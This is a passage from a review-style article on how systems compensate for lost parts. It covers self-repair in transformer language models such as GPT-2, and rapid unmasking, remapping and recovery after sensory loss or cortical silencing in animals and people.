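This figure of 30 per cent is less reliable than it seems. The share was far above 100 per cent on some tokens and negative on others, so Rushing and Nanda set values below 0 to 0 and values above 100 to 100 before averaging. The average would also be 30 per cent if normalization more than made up the loss on three tokens out of ten and made it worse on the other seven, even though no token would have a value near 30. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge a similar interpretation and say the figure is best treated as a sign that the effect exists.

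Their discussion also describes the figure as up to around 30 per cent of *self-repair*, which is a different quantity. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, of which normalization contributes 0.15. Normalization then accounts for 30 per cent of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

### Two checks from 2026

Two later studies examined whether normalization could explain the compensation they found, and both concluded that it explains little. In each model, Ahmad and colleagues identify one or two neurons that contribute much of the model's verdict on whether a statement is true or false. They push these neurons' activity towards its value on the opposite statement and measure how much the contributions of later units change. They use "recruitment" to mean an increase in a unit's support for the correct verdict.

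If only the divisor changed, each unit's contribution would be multiplied by S/S′. This ratio is always positive, so a unit that had opposed the correct verdict could not end up supporting it, yet some units did. On true statements, the contribution of one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B went from −2.86 to about +4.08 under the strongest intervention, a change of 6.94. The ratio was 0.890, so rescaling alone would have moved the contribution to about −2.55, which is 4.5 per cent of the change. This was the highest share in an audit of twelve cases, which covered one unit in each of three models under four combinations of statement type and intervention strength. In half of the cases, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction.

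Ahmad and colleagues caution that the result does not apply to ordinary deletions. Their intervention replaces a neuron's output with an opposing one, which at high strengths is larger than the original, so the stream can grow, as it did in the Qwen case. Deletions tend to shrink the stream, and for those they still recommend holding the divisor fixed.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set three heads in GPT-2 Small to zero. These heads normally help the model pick the right name in sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Eight other heads are known to serve as backups. The researchers scored every remaining head by how much its importance grew once the three were gone. To remove the influence of normalization, they recorded the divisors of every normalization layer in the intact run and reused them in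 the ablated runs.

With the divisors fixed, the backup heads kept 81 per cent of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero. The chance that a randomly chosen backup head would score higher than a randomly chosen other head rose from 94.1 to 98.3 per cent. Normalization had thus inflated the scores of the other heads and added somewhat to those of the backup heads.

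### Why the figures don't conflict

| Study | Intervention | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Replace one head's output with its output on another text | About 30 per cent, from the final normalization | The ablated head's direct effect, capped token by token |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Push one or two neurons towards the opposite value | At most 4.5 per cent, from the final normalization | The change in one later unit's contribution |
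| Gong and colleagues | Set three heads to zero | About 19 per cent, from all normalization layers | The growth in the backup heads' importance |

The main difference is what the ratio multiplies. In the worked example, a ratio of 1.02 added 0.29 to the correct token's logit, which was 58 per cent of the lost direct effect. If a later head in the same ablated run raises its contribution from 0.2 to 0.5, the ratio multiplies only the original 0.2, so rescaling accounts for 0.004 of the 0.3 increase, or just over 1 per cent. The same change in the divisor can therefore cause much of the self-repair in the logit while contributing almost nothing to the change in any particular component.

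The 19 per cent figure needs a further adjustment. Gong and colleagues measure importance with squared changes in the logits, and squaring enlarges the effect of rescaling. If every logit change grew by 10 per cent, the measure would grow by 21 per cent. In addition to the final divisor, they fixed the divisors inside the network, which affect what later heads and MLPs receive.

Together, the results suggest that normalization restores part of the logit lost when researchers delete a head, but doesn't explain why particular later components take on a larger role. Its share also depends on whether researchers report a single logit or the difference between the logits of two candidate names, which is usually much smaller. In GPT-2 Small, that difference averages 2.57 on the name task, so a ratio of 1.02 would add only about 0.05.

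### GPT-2 without layer normalization

Removing normalization from a model altogether seems like the obvious way to settle its role. Heimersheim tried replacing every divisor in GPT-2 Small with a constant, and the model broke beyond repair. It survived when he replaced them one at a time and trained the model a little further after each step, on about 500 million tokens in total. Its prediction error, measured as cross-entropy loss, ended at 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training and kept its normalization. (Reusing the divisors from an intact run, as Gong and colleagues do, is much gentler, because each token keeps the value that the network computed for it.)

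In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They also trained the models to keep the size of the residual stream similar across positions. The loss rose by 0.03 to 0.10 on text filtered to remove unfamiliar tokens, and longer training didn't close the gap.

These models provide another estimate of how much the final division matters. Baroni and colleagues calculated each head's effect on the correct logit twice, once with the divisor fixed and once by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the divisor. In the original GPT-2 Small, the two results differed on average by 49 per cent of the size of the recomputed effect. In the model without layer normalization, they were identical. The 49 per cent average covers all heads, not just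 tokens where a head does especially well, so it supports Rushing and Nanda's claim that rescaling is too large to ignore. But it ignores the signs of the differences, so it doesn't show how often rescaling offsets a loss rather than adding to it.

The division also affects confidence in the intact network. The last MLP contains a few "confidence neurons", which have large output weights but push all logits about equally. They mainly lengthen the stream, which increases the divisor and lowers the model's confidence in its prediction. Baroni and colleagues set three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium to their average activity. This raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without layer normalization, which was already overconfident. An ablation that shortens the stream raises confidence, so part of the apparent repair may just be this increase.

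If ablating heads in these models showed less self-repair, the cause could be either the missing division or the extra training, which changed the weights. The 49 per cent gap rose to 58 per cent in a copy of GPT-2 Small that had extra training but kept its normalization, and confidence neurons also mattered less in a similarly retrained copy of GPT-2 Medium. Removing normalization also reduced the share of heads in GPT-2 Medium that give at least 30 per cent of their attention to the first token, from 55 to 45 per cent. Fixing the divisors during an ablation avoids the confounding effect of retraining because it leaves the weights unchanged.

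### Softmax redistribution

Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, a quick method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping activity between two runs. Removing layer normalization did not improve the estimates, although many researchers had blamed it for the method's errors. Other nonlinear steps in the network must cause these errors, and one of those steps is also a form of normalization.

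An attention head gives each earlier position a score and turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

weight of position i = exp(scoreᵢ) / (exp(score₁) + exp(score₂) + …)

Softmax attention has the same form as the cortical equation, with exp(score) as the drive and no constant in the denominator. The weights sum to 1, so if one falls, the others must rise. In *Correcting gradient-based circuit localization via interaction-aware backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) identify this redistribution as a form of self-repair inside attention that can hide the influence of important scores.

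Suppose a head attends to three positions with scores of 2, 2 and 0. The first two hold the same useful information, with a value of 1, and the third holds none. The weights are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, so the head's output is 0.94. If an ablation earlier in the network lowers the first score to 0, the second position's weight rises to 0.79 and the output is still 0.89. If the divisor had stayed the same, the output would have dropped to 0.53. The same happens if only the second score falls. If both fall to 0, the output drops to 0.67. Testing the scores one at a time would therefore suggest that each adds only about 0.04 to the output, although lowering both reduces it by 0.27.

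Softmax redistribution, unlike the final division, can restore lost information if another position holds a copy. If that position holds something else, the head passes on more of that instead. Redistribution occurs only when an ablation changes a head's scores. Replacing the head's own output doesn't trigger it, because the head has already computed its attention weights. Fixing the divisors of layer normalization doesn't prevent redistribution in later heads, so a researcher who wants to rule it out also has to fix those heads' attention weights.

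## Recordings in the minutes after a sensory input is lost

Division makes surviving neurons respond more strongly to stimuli that already drove them. Physiologists have also recorded neurons that began responding to quite different stimuli within minutes of losing their usual input. In most of these experiments, the researchers cut or numbed a nerve and left the brain undamaged. In the balanced-network model, the signal instead keeps arriving but some of the neurons that represent it die.

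Much of this work concerns the primary somatosensory cortex, the first area of cortex to process touch. It contains a map of the body, in which neighbouring patches of skin mostly send their signals to neighbouring patches of cortex. The area for the thumb, for example, lies beside the area for the index finger. A neuron's receptive field is the area of skin where a touch makes the neuron fire. For a neuron in the visual cortex, it is the part of the view where a stimulus makes the neuron fire. To draw the map, a physiologist lowers an electrode into the cortex at many points and finds the receptive field at each one.

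### How unmasking works

The nerve fibres that carry touch signals towards the cortex branch widely, so each point in the cortex gets input from much more skin than its receptive field covers. Inhibition normally masks most of this extra input, and a loss of inhibition can unmask it.

In a hypothetical example, a neuron in the thumb's territory fires when its net input is above 2. A touch on the thumb supplies 10 units of excitation and a touch on the wrist supplies 4. The thumb's nerves maintain 3 units of inhibition on the neuron at all times. Touching the thumb therefore gives a net input of 7 and the neuron fires, but touching the wrist gives 1 and it doesn't. If an experimenter cuts the thumb's nerves, the inhibition stops. A touch on the wrist now gives 4 and the neuron fires, although its wrist synapses are as strong as before.

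The inhibition in this example must be tonic, meaning it continues even when nothing touches the thumb. Otherwise, a touch on the wrist alone would make the neuron fire in an intact animal.

Two slower processes could produce the same new response. One is sprouting, in which axons grow branches to neurons they did not reach before. This takes days or longer, so it can't explain a response that appears within minutes. The other is synaptic strengthening, which might raise the wrist's input from 4 to 6, enough to fire the neuron despite the 3 units of inhibition. Early Hebbian strengthening could produce a response within minutes.

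Restoring the lost input is a better test. If the neuron had only lost inhibition, the new response should disappear soon after the thumb's nerves start working again, whereas a strengthened synapse would make the response last longer.

### Removing or numbing a digit

Calford and Tweedale (1988), in *Immediate and chronic changes in responses of somatosensory cortex in adult flying-fox*, studied a large fruit bat whose forelimb has a single exposed digit, the thumb. They amputated the thumb and recorded from its area of the cortex. Neurons there responded immediately to touch on what was left of the digit and on nearby parts of the hand, arm and wing. Over the following week, these enlarged receptive fields shrank until they covered only the skin around the wound. Calford and Tweedale attribute the immediate response to a loss of inhibition and suggest that the fields shrank as the inhibitory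 balance returned.

In *Acute changes in cutaneous receptive fields in primary somatosensory cortex after digit denervation*, Calford and Tweedale compared amputation with local anaesthesia and found similar initial effects. Amputating the thumb gave neurons large new receptive fields on the wrist, the forearm and the wing membranes, even where part of the original field survived. In the anaesthesia experiments, the numbed skin began to drive the neurons again after 10 to 30 minutes. The expanded fields lasted a little longer and then shrank. This reversal is good evidence that the expansion did not depend on new connections. Because the fields took a little longer to shrink, a brief change in synapses remains possible, though Calford and Tweedale call the effect "mechanistic" rather than "plastic".

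The same thing happens in monkeys. Calford and Tweedale (1991), in *Immediate expansion of receptive fields of neurons in area 3b of macaque monkeys*, recorded from the part of the somatosensory cortex with the most finely organised map of the skin. They amputated a digit in two animals and found new receptive fields that extended from the wound, often onto the adjacent digits. In three others, they numbed a digit and recorded from matching points in both hemispheres. Each hemisphere mainly handles touch from the opposite side of the body, so one set of electrodes recorded neurons with receptive fields on the unaffected hand. Those fields also expanded, and they contracted again on the same schedule as the fields on the numbed hand.

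The expansion in the second hemisphere probably happened because the numbed digit normally helps maintain inhibition on both sides of the brain. Compensation is a less likely explanation, because the hand that hemisphere serves had lost no input. Calford and Tweedale could not identify the circuit responsible, but they cite work in other species suggesting that central inhibitory circuits get their main input from C fibres, thin nerve fibres that mostly carry signals about pain and temperature.

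Raccoons respond differently. Turnbull and Rasmusson, in *Acute effects of total or partial digit denervation on raccoon somatosensory cortex*, recorded during the first 16 hours after cutting some or all of the nerves to a digit. With all four nerves cut, about half of the recording sites in the affected region showed inhibitory responses. Turnbull and Rasmusson, in *Chronic effects of total or partial digit denervation on raccoon somatosensory cortex*, followed the change over the next months:

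| Time since amputation | Sites with inhibitory responses | Sites that a light touch could excite |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after | 50% | 4% |
| First three weeks | 35% | 14% |
| After two months | Almost none | 50% |

Losing an input mainly exposed hidden excitation in the flying fox, but mainly hidden inhibition in the raccoon, where excitation took weeks to become common. This may be because each digit has an unusually large and separate territory in the raccoon's cortex, which would leave less overlapping input to unmask. The later changes in the raccoon look like plasticity. *Reorganization of raccoon somatosensory cortex following removal of the fifth digit* (1982) reports that neurons responded more readily and tended to have smaller receptive fields at 16 weeks than at 8, and attributes the pace of these changes to extensive anatomical change.

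### Early and late maps in monkeys

Michael Merzenich and his colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind. They cut the median nerve, which carries touch signals from the palm side of the thumb, index and middle fingers, in adult owl and squirrel monkeys and tied it off to stop it regrowing. *Topographic reorganization of somatosensory cortical areas 3b and 1 in adult monkeys* (1983) reports that two to nine months later, inputs from the surrounding skin completely occupied the nerve's former territory. Some of this skin had produced no detectable response there before the cut. Merzenich and his co-workers (1984) mapped the cortex again in owl monkeys that had lost the middle finger, or the index and middle fingers, two to eight months earlier.

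Maps made months later can't show when the change happened, but another of the group's experiments in 1983 followed it from the first day. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) points out that most of the new responses were present immediately after the nerve was cut. On the first day, touching the hairy back of the fingers activated the area that had responded to the palm side, much as it did 144 days later.

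At first the receptive fields were large and disorganised, and fields at distant points in the cortex overlapped as much as fields at neighbouring points. Over weeks and months the fields became smaller, and the overlap between two neurons' fields came to depend on the distance between the neurons, as it does in a normal map. Makin and Krakauer cite proposals that disinhibition explains the large early fields and Hebbian learning explains their later refinement. A researcher who had looked only after five months could easily have concluded that slow rewiring caused a change that mostly happened on the first day.

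### Retinal lesions and artificial scotomas

Similar experiments in vision show the spatial limits of unmasking. Gilbert and Wiesel (1992), in *Receptive field dynamics in adult primary visual cortex*, destroyed small matching spots in both retinas and recorded from the same cortical sites before and within minutes after the damage. Neurons with receptive fields near the edge of the blind area, or scotoma, immediately had much larger fields. Neurons deeper inside the affected region fell silent and recovered only after some months, when they responded to parts of the view around the scotoma.

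The thalamic relay to the visual cortex still had a large silent region at that point, so the late recovery probably came from connections within the cortex. Gilbert, Das and colleagues (1996) suggest in *Spatial integration and cortical dynamics* that the connections that let a neuron combine information from a wide part of the visual field also make this plasticity possible. On this account, the immediate change could extend only as far as existing connections were strong enough to drive a neuron.

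*A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in* describes the evidence from single-neuron recordings in vision as conflicting. It also reports that in adult mammals, changes within hours of a retinal lesion occur only if input from the other eye is missing too.

Receptive fields can change without injury. In *Dynamic changes in receptive-field size in cat primary visual cortex*, Pettet and Gilbert (1992) showed cats a moving pattern with a blank patch, called an artificial scotoma, over a neuron's receptive field. After about ten minutes, the receptive field had grown to about five times its original area on average, and it shrank again when they stimulated its centre.

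Brain scans of people show changes too, but a scan pools the activity of many neurons. Haak, Cornelissen and Morland (2012), in *Population Receptive Field Dynamics in Human Visual Cortex*, masked the centre of the visual field in twelve volunteers and found that the pooled receptive fields changed in position and size. They attribute this partly to feedback from higher visual areas and partly to scatter, meaning that neurons at one point in the cortex have slightly different receptive fields. If a mask silences some of these neurons, the average of the rest shifts even though no neuron's receptive field has changed.

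In *Cortical response to transient and long-term visual field loss*, healthy volunteers temporarily saw only the central 10 degrees of their visual field. Their pooled receptive fields grew in the primary visual cortex but shrank in the next two visual areas. A general release from inhibition would presumably have enlarged them in all three areas.

### A wider field or a higher gain

DeAngelis, Anzai and colleagues (1995), in *Receptive field structure in the visual cortex*, challenged the reported expansion of receptive fields under artificial scotomas. They measured them in more detail in cats and concluded that selective stimulation around a receptive field could change how strongly a neuron responded without changing the field's size.

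Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes when a bar of light appears at the centre of its receptive field, 6 when the bar is one degree away, and 2 when it is two degrees away. If the experimenter counts only positions that produce at least 3 spikes, the field extends one degree in each direction. If the neuron's gain then doubles, the three responses become 20, 12 and 4, and the field seems to extend two degrees, although the neuron has no new input and its response at two degrees is still a fifth of its response at the centre.

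This objection matters less for the amputation experiments, because in many of them the neuron had lost its whole receptive field and had no remaining response to scale up. But a rise in gain could still lift a hidden input above the firing threshold, and recording spikes alone would not be enough to distinguish this from a loss of inhibition.

### Blocking inhibition directly

In *Reshaping the cortical motor map by unmasking latent intracortical connections*, Jacobs and Donoghue (1991) tested the role of inhibition in rats' primary motor cortex, which helps control movement. Physiologists map this area by stimulating one point after another with a weak current and noting which body part moves. Within hours of a cut to a motor nerve, stimulating the points that used to move the affected body part moves neighbouring body parts instead.

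Jacobs and Donoghue left the nerves intact and used a drug to block inhibition in the forelimb's territory of the map. Stimulating the neighbouring whisker territory then moved the forelimb. The connections between the two territories must therefore have existed already, and inhibition must have prevented them from producing a movement. The experiment shows that a loss of inhibition is enough to change the map. It doesn't prove that cutting a nerve changes the map in the same way, though the speed of the change after a cut makes this plausible.

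Brasil-Neto, Cohen and colleagues (1992) looked for a similar effect in people. They numbed volunteers' forearms and applied transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a magnetic pulse through the skull that makes muscles twitch. Twitches in the muscles just above the numbed region grew within minutes and returned to normal after the anaesthetic wore off. The quick recovery is again evidence against new connections. However, a change in the spinal cord can also make twitches larger, so this measurement alone can't show that the effect is in the cortex.

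### Numbing a finger in the scanner

Experimenters can still touch a numbed finger, unlike an amputated one. Wesselink, Sanders and colleagues (2022), in *Malleability of the cortical hand map following a finger nerve block*, used this to check whether the usual way of drawing maps creates the appearance of change. They scanned healthy volunteers twice with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, and numbed the right index finger with an injection for one of the sessions. The volunteers could then tell the direction of a grating pressed against that finger only 53 per cent of the time, about chance, compared with 98 per cent in the other session.

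Researchers usually draw finger maps with a "winner-takes-all" rule, which assigns each point in the cortex to the finger that activates it most. Suppose a point responds at 10 to the index finger, 6 to the middle finger and 4 to the thumb, so the map assigns it to the index finger. If the index finger is amputated, researchers can no longer test it, and the map assigns the point to the middle finger. The middle finger then appears to have taken over the point, even if the point still responds to it at 6.

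Wesselink and colleagues found this pattern. When they left the index finger out of the analysis for the numbed session but included it for the normal session, the neighbouring fingers seemed to have spread into its territory. When they left it out for both sessions, the nerve block made no significant difference. When they included it for both, the neighbouring fingers' gain in territory fell just short of statistical significance. Average activity in the index finger's territory did not rise significantly when the researchers touched the neighbouring fingers, and it fell when the volunteers moved them.

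The block also affected the rest of the hand area, where points that preferred one of the other four fingers became about 22 per cent less selective for it. Wesselink and colleagues had expected losing input from one finger to affect the others, because the same neurons help represent several fingers. Using analyses based on this overlap, they conclude that a representation of the numbed finger persisted. Based on a computer model, they attribute both the local stability and the wider changes to shared processing across the hand area combined with homeostatic mechanisms.

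The recordings from flying foxes and macaques suggest that numbing a digit unmasks input from its neighbours, yet in these scans the neighbours did not produce more activity in the numbed digit's territory. The method may be one reason for the difference, because the blood-oxygen signal reflects the input that neurons receive as well as the spikes they fire. A hidden input could show up in the scan before the block, when it did not yet make any neuron fire, and unmasking it might then add little to the signal. So the scans don't refute unmasking, but they do weaken claims of a takeover that rest on winner-takes-all maps.

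### The dispute over reorganisation

Many neuroscientists call all these changes cortical reorganisation. Makin and Krakauer argue that the term should apply only if an area takes on a new function. By their definition, the area must receive an input it did not have before (or, in motor cortex, produce a new output) and perform a new computation on it, and the rest of the brain must use the result in behaviour. They conclude that reorganisation in this sense does not exist. Unmasking does not meet the first requirement because the input was already there.

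They illustrate the argument with a study of the mouse's whisker cortex. Each whisker has its own small patch there, but many neurons in a patch also respond to neighbouring whiskers. The researchers destroyed one whisker's patch by inducing a stroke. At first, fewer neurons in the surrounding patches responded to that whisker, whereas more should have responded if those patches had taken over the lost patch's work. The number later returned to normal, but the responses stayed weak unless the researchers plucked all the other whiskers to make the mouse rely on this one. Even then, the responses grew stronger only in neurons that had responded to the whisker before the stroke.

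The result that is hardest for Makin and Krakauer to explain comes from monkeys that had lost all sensation from one arm years earlier. Tim Pons and colleagues found that touching the monkeys' faces activated the whole arm and hand territory. According to *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training*, this covered 10 to 14 millimetres of cortex, whereas earlier work on single fingers had suggested a limit of about 2 millimetres. Few axons cross the border between the face and hand territories, so ordinary unmasking within the cortex seems unable to explain this result.

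Makin and Krakauer reply that the change happened in the brainstem. Later experimenters inactivated the brainstem nucleus that relays signals from the hand, and the cortex's hand territory stopped responding to touch on the face. Inactivating the cortex's face territory had no such effect. The hand territory therefore still received its input by the usual route, but touching the face now activated that route as well. This is persuasive evidence that the change took place in the brainstem, but it doesn't settle whether the brainstem grew new connections or strengthened old ones. Reorganisation may therefore have occurred at a lower level than researchers had assumed.

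Earlier studies mostly compared people with amputations to people with both arms, which did not show what the amputees' own body maps had looked like before surgery. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) scanned three adults twice before a planned amputation and several times afterwards, for up to five years in one case. The participants moved their fingers and pursed their lips in the scanner. After surgery, they attempted the same finger movements with their phantom hand, the missing hand they could still feel.

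Each finger's activity pattern six months after surgery correlated with its pattern before surgery, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.91. The researchers also trained a classifier to identify finger movements from the scans made before surgery and tested it on each participant's last scan. It was right 90, 67 and 89 per cent of the time, well above chance. The participant with the lowest score had impaired control of the hand before the amputation. Lip activity did not move into the hand region, and it was no greater there than in the comparison group.

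The before-and-after design makes this strong evidence against a complete takeover, but there were only three participants, and the first scan after surgery took place at three months, so the study didn't test for unmasking in the first minutes. It also relied on movement, and an attempt to move a phantom finger sends signals from other parts of the brain into the somatosensory cortex. Schone and colleagues think such signals may maintain the map. The hand area might keep its map for these signals and still respond to touch elsewhere on the body. Schone and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think preservation and reorganisation can coexist.

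The brain's maps of the fingers can change when their input changes. Weber, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps*, studied 21 patients whose surgeons had rejoined a cut nerve in the hand. As the fibres regrow, many of them reach the wrong patch of skin. Touch on the patients' fingers produced more activity than in 30 healthy people, and the responses were arranged differently. Finger patterns were also less typical in the hemisphere that serves the uninjured hand, which the researchers had not expected. They attribute the altered maps mainly to the misdirected fibres and think the circuits in the cortex may have stayed largely the same.

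Loss before birth may have wider effects. *Global remapping of the sensory homunculus emerges early in childhood development* compares children aged five to seven with adults, all born without one hand. In both groups, remapping affected the entire body map, and a model based on homeostatic plasticity could account for it. This fits the idea that deprivation changes the balance among existing inputs, but the change covers much more of the map than the experiments on loss in adulthood suggest.

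Some of the disagreement is over what "reorganization" means. *Somatotopic Organization of the Ventroposterior Nucleus of the Thalamus in Macaque Monkeys* uses the word for any case in which neurons that have lost their input come to respond to intact inputs, and unmasking easily qualifies. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* treats Makin and Krakauer's stricter definition as one position in a wider debate about the term. Makin and Krakauer deny that they are only arguing about words, because reorganization in the strict sense implies that a patch of cortex can take on a new function. The evidence from adults favours them on that question, but researchers who use the term more loosely can accept nearly all of the same findings.

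### Whether unmasked responses help

After a finger is amputated, the cortex has no signal from it left to represent, whereas the neurons in Barrett and colleagues' model still have a signal to represent. If the cortical area that served the finger responds to a neighbouring finger instead, the brain could gain at most extra processing for that neighbouring finger.

Researchers have mostly failed to find this benefit. Makin and Krakauer report that people who have lost a finger are no better at detecting faint touches or distinguishing fine details with the fingers beside it. Earlier studies had found a sharper sense of touch on amputees' stumps, but later work challenged those findings, and any remaining advantage may come from practice. People with retinal damage often see the surrounding pattern continue across the blind area. This filling-in is instant, but *A new taxonomy for perceptual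 filling-in* notes that it doesn't make them better at judging whether lines on either side of the gap are aligned.

An unmasked response could cause other brain areas to misinterpret where a touch occurred. When researchers stimulated the hand territory of a paralysed patient through implanted electrodes, the patient felt touch on the hand, although no sensory signals from the hand could reach the brain. Other areas evidently still treated activity in that territory as information about the hand. If touching the face activated the same neurons, the patient might feel the touch on the hand. Some amputees report such sensations, but Makin and Krakauer say that in controlled experiments amputees report them no more often than other people do. The unmasked activity may be too weak to improve or distort perception.

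Researchers also once linked remapping to phantom pain, on the theory that a mismatch between the old and new maps causes pain. *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation* (Makin, Scholz and colleagues, 2015) found that remapping and phantom pain were independent. Likewise, Weber and colleagues found no credible link between altered finger maps and patients' impairments after nerve repair.

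The immediate response is probably a side effect of lost inhibition, at least in touch. The shrinking fields in the flying fox and the expansion on the unaffected side in macaques also support this explanation. A part that becomes more active after a loss may have lost something that opposed it, so increased activity alone does not show that it has taken over the missing part's work. A related problem arises with counterweights in transformers, which oppose another component less once that component is removed.

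To show that a new response helps, an experimenter has to suppress it and see whether behaviour gets worse. Makin and Krakauer describe such an experiment on three cats deafened soon after birth. Cooling a higher auditory area on one side nearly abolished the cats' ability to locate visual targets on the opposite side, but did not affect vision in hearing cats. The deaf cats were therefore using the area for vision, though plasticity had had years to act as they developed. None of the recordings made within minutes of an amputation or nerve block included such a test.

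## Brief silencing in behaving animals and people

Cooling, the method used in the deaf cats, is one of several ways to switch off brain tissue temporarily. Temporary silencing is better than a lesion for studying fast compensation because the experimenter can test behaviour within seconds of the loss, before axons could have grown or homeostatic plasticity could have acted. Trials with and without silencing can also alternate within a single session, so each animal serves as its own comparison.

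### How quickly each method acts

In optogenetics, researchers give neurons a light-sensitive protein and then control their firing with light. To silence a patch of cortex, they can either inhibit its excitatory neurons directly or drive its inhibitory neurons, which then suppress the rest. Chemogenetics works in a similar way but uses a drug that acts only on the altered neurons. In magnetic stimulation (TMS), a single pulse disturbs the tissue beneath the coil very briefly, whereas a long train of pulses can reduce its excitability for minutes afterwards. The durations below come from Bell and Bultitude and from *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*

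| Method | Time to take effect | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Optogenetics | Milliseconds | Milliseconds to hours |
| Magnetic stimulation | Milliseconds for a single pulse | Milliseconds to minutes |
| Cooling | Several minutes | Firing can take up to an hour to recover |
| Chemogenetics | Minutes | Up to hours |
| Injected drugs | 10 to 20 minutes | A few hours, with traces for up to 24 hours |

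A drug takes many minutes to reach full effect, which can give the rest of the brain far more time than it needs to adjust. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes an experiment in which researchers used light to suppress a common type of inhibitory neuron in one layer of the cortex. Neurons of the same type in downstream layers became more active, which suggests that the circuit can correct an imbalance between excitation and inhibition within milliseconds.

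The methods differ in more than speed. Patients with permanent damage to the frontal eye fields, an area that helps control gaze, are worse at holding back eye movements, yet TMS over the same area made healthy people better at it. Bell and Bultitude caution that such conflicts don't always come from reorganisation after the lesion. For example, some techniques also cut or silence nerve fibres that pass through the area, and it is unclear exactly how TMS acts on the tissue.

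### Silencing one hemisphere or both

The clearest case of fast recovery comes from mice that have to remember a decision for a second or two. A mouse feels a pole with its whiskers, waits through a delay, and licks left or right at a "go" cue, depending on where the pole was. During the delay, many neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), a premotor area at the front of each hemisphere, fire at different rates depending on which way the mouse is about to lick. This difference, called selectivity, usually grows as the cue approaches.

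Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, used light to silence the ALM during the task. When they silenced it in one hemisphere, the activity that drives the specific upcoming movement returned quickly after the light went off. It caught up with its normal course rather than resuming from where it had stopped. The silencing hardly impaired behaviour if it ended at least 0.3 seconds before the cue. When they silenced both hemispheres, selectivity for the upcoming movement did not recover.

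A burst of firing often follows when silencing ends, and in mice trained to grab food, switching the motor cortex back on can trigger the whole grabbing movement. This rebound would not by itself explain the recovery, because a general rebound should also follow silencing of both hemispheres and would not produce the correct activity for a left or a right lick. The information about the decision must have come from the hemisphere that was still working. Li and colleagues also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres, and found that each ALM could maintain planning activity on its own.

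After two-sided silencing, the mice still lick, but in a random direction, and activity in the ALM on each trial still predicts that direction. This suggests that the mice have lost the memory of the decision rather than the ability to act on one.

The intact hemisphere acts as a backup. Its ALM only has to keep its own activity going and pass it back to the silenced side, whereas the surviving neurons in Barrett and colleagues' model have to fire more to replace the dead ones. The intact side cannot fully compensate while the silencing lasts, and mice lick too often towards the silenced side if the light stays on until the cue. The same area can therefore look nearly dispensable when the silencing stops a few hundred milliseconds before the movement, but clearly important when it does not.

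### Why a second copy is not enough

Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, recorded an average of 71 neurons in each hemisphere, both hemispheres at once, during the same task. In the intact brain, activity in the two ALMs almost always indicated the same choice, and activity in either one predicted which way the mouse would lick. This evidence alone would suggest that every mouse could cope with briefly losing one side.

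In many mice, the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM) in each hemisphere kept its selectivity while the other side was silenced. In others, silencing the left ALM abolished selectivity in the right, but silencing the right barely affected the left. Chen and colleagues define modularity as the fraction of its selectivity that a hemisphere keeps while the other is silenced. Modularity varied along a continuum from session to session.

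Modularity strongly predicted recovery. On average, over 79 sessions in 27 mice, one-sided silencing did little harm. Selectivity at the end of the delay fell from 2.87 spikes per second on normal trials to 2.24, and correct choices fell from 83.9 per cent to 77.3. But the outcome varied. Selectivity returned on both sides when both hemispheres were highly modular, whereas if the right ALM depended on the left, silencing the left removed selectivity from both, and it did not return.

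The dependence came at least partly from the task. The mice felt the pole with their right whiskers, which send their signals mainly to the left hemisphere. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on the left, the asymmetry reversed, and the right ALM drove the left. Lesion studies of this area could therefore lead to different conclusions about the same hemisphere depending on which whiskers the mice had used in training.

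A robust pair of hemispheres has to meet two conflicting demands. During the silencing, the intact side must ignore the silenced one. Afterwards, the silenced side must be strongly influenced by the intact one. To see how the mice managed both, Chen and colleagues fitted a simple model to trials without any silencing:

next activity = α × own activity + β × other hemisphere's activity

Activity here means how strongly a hemisphere's neurons signal one choice over the other. The model fitted one value of β for when a hemisphere's own signal was strong and another for when it was weak. In nearly all sessions the two values differed, and the other hemisphere had less influence when a hemisphere's own signal was strong. Chen and colleagues call this state-dependent gating.

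An invented example shows why gating helps. Both hemispheres' signals start at 10. An experimenter holds the left one at 0 for four steps, then releases it for three. With gating, α is always 0.95, while β is 0.05 when a hemisphere's own signal is above 5 and 0.3 when it is below. The other rows use a single β, with α chosen so that an undisturbed pair stays at 10.

| Constructed example | Right, when silencing ends | Left, three steps later | Right, three steps later |
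|---|---|---|---|
| Always weak influence (β = 0.05) | 8.1 | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| Always strong influence (β = 0.3) | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Gated influence | 8.1 | 6.7 | 7.3 |

If the influence is always weak, the right hemisphere keeps the memory but barely helps the left to recover it. If it is always strong, silencing the left also disrupts the right, and both lose most of the memory. With gating, the right keeps the memory and then quickly restores it in the left.

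The gating that Chen and colleagues inferred from ordinary trials predicted how well neurons and behaviour recovered on silenced trials in the same sessions. In a more direct test, they silenced one side late in the delay. The other side was disrupted less when its signal was already strong, though this result only passed a one-tailed test at the 5 per cent level. How the circuit produces the gating remains unknown.

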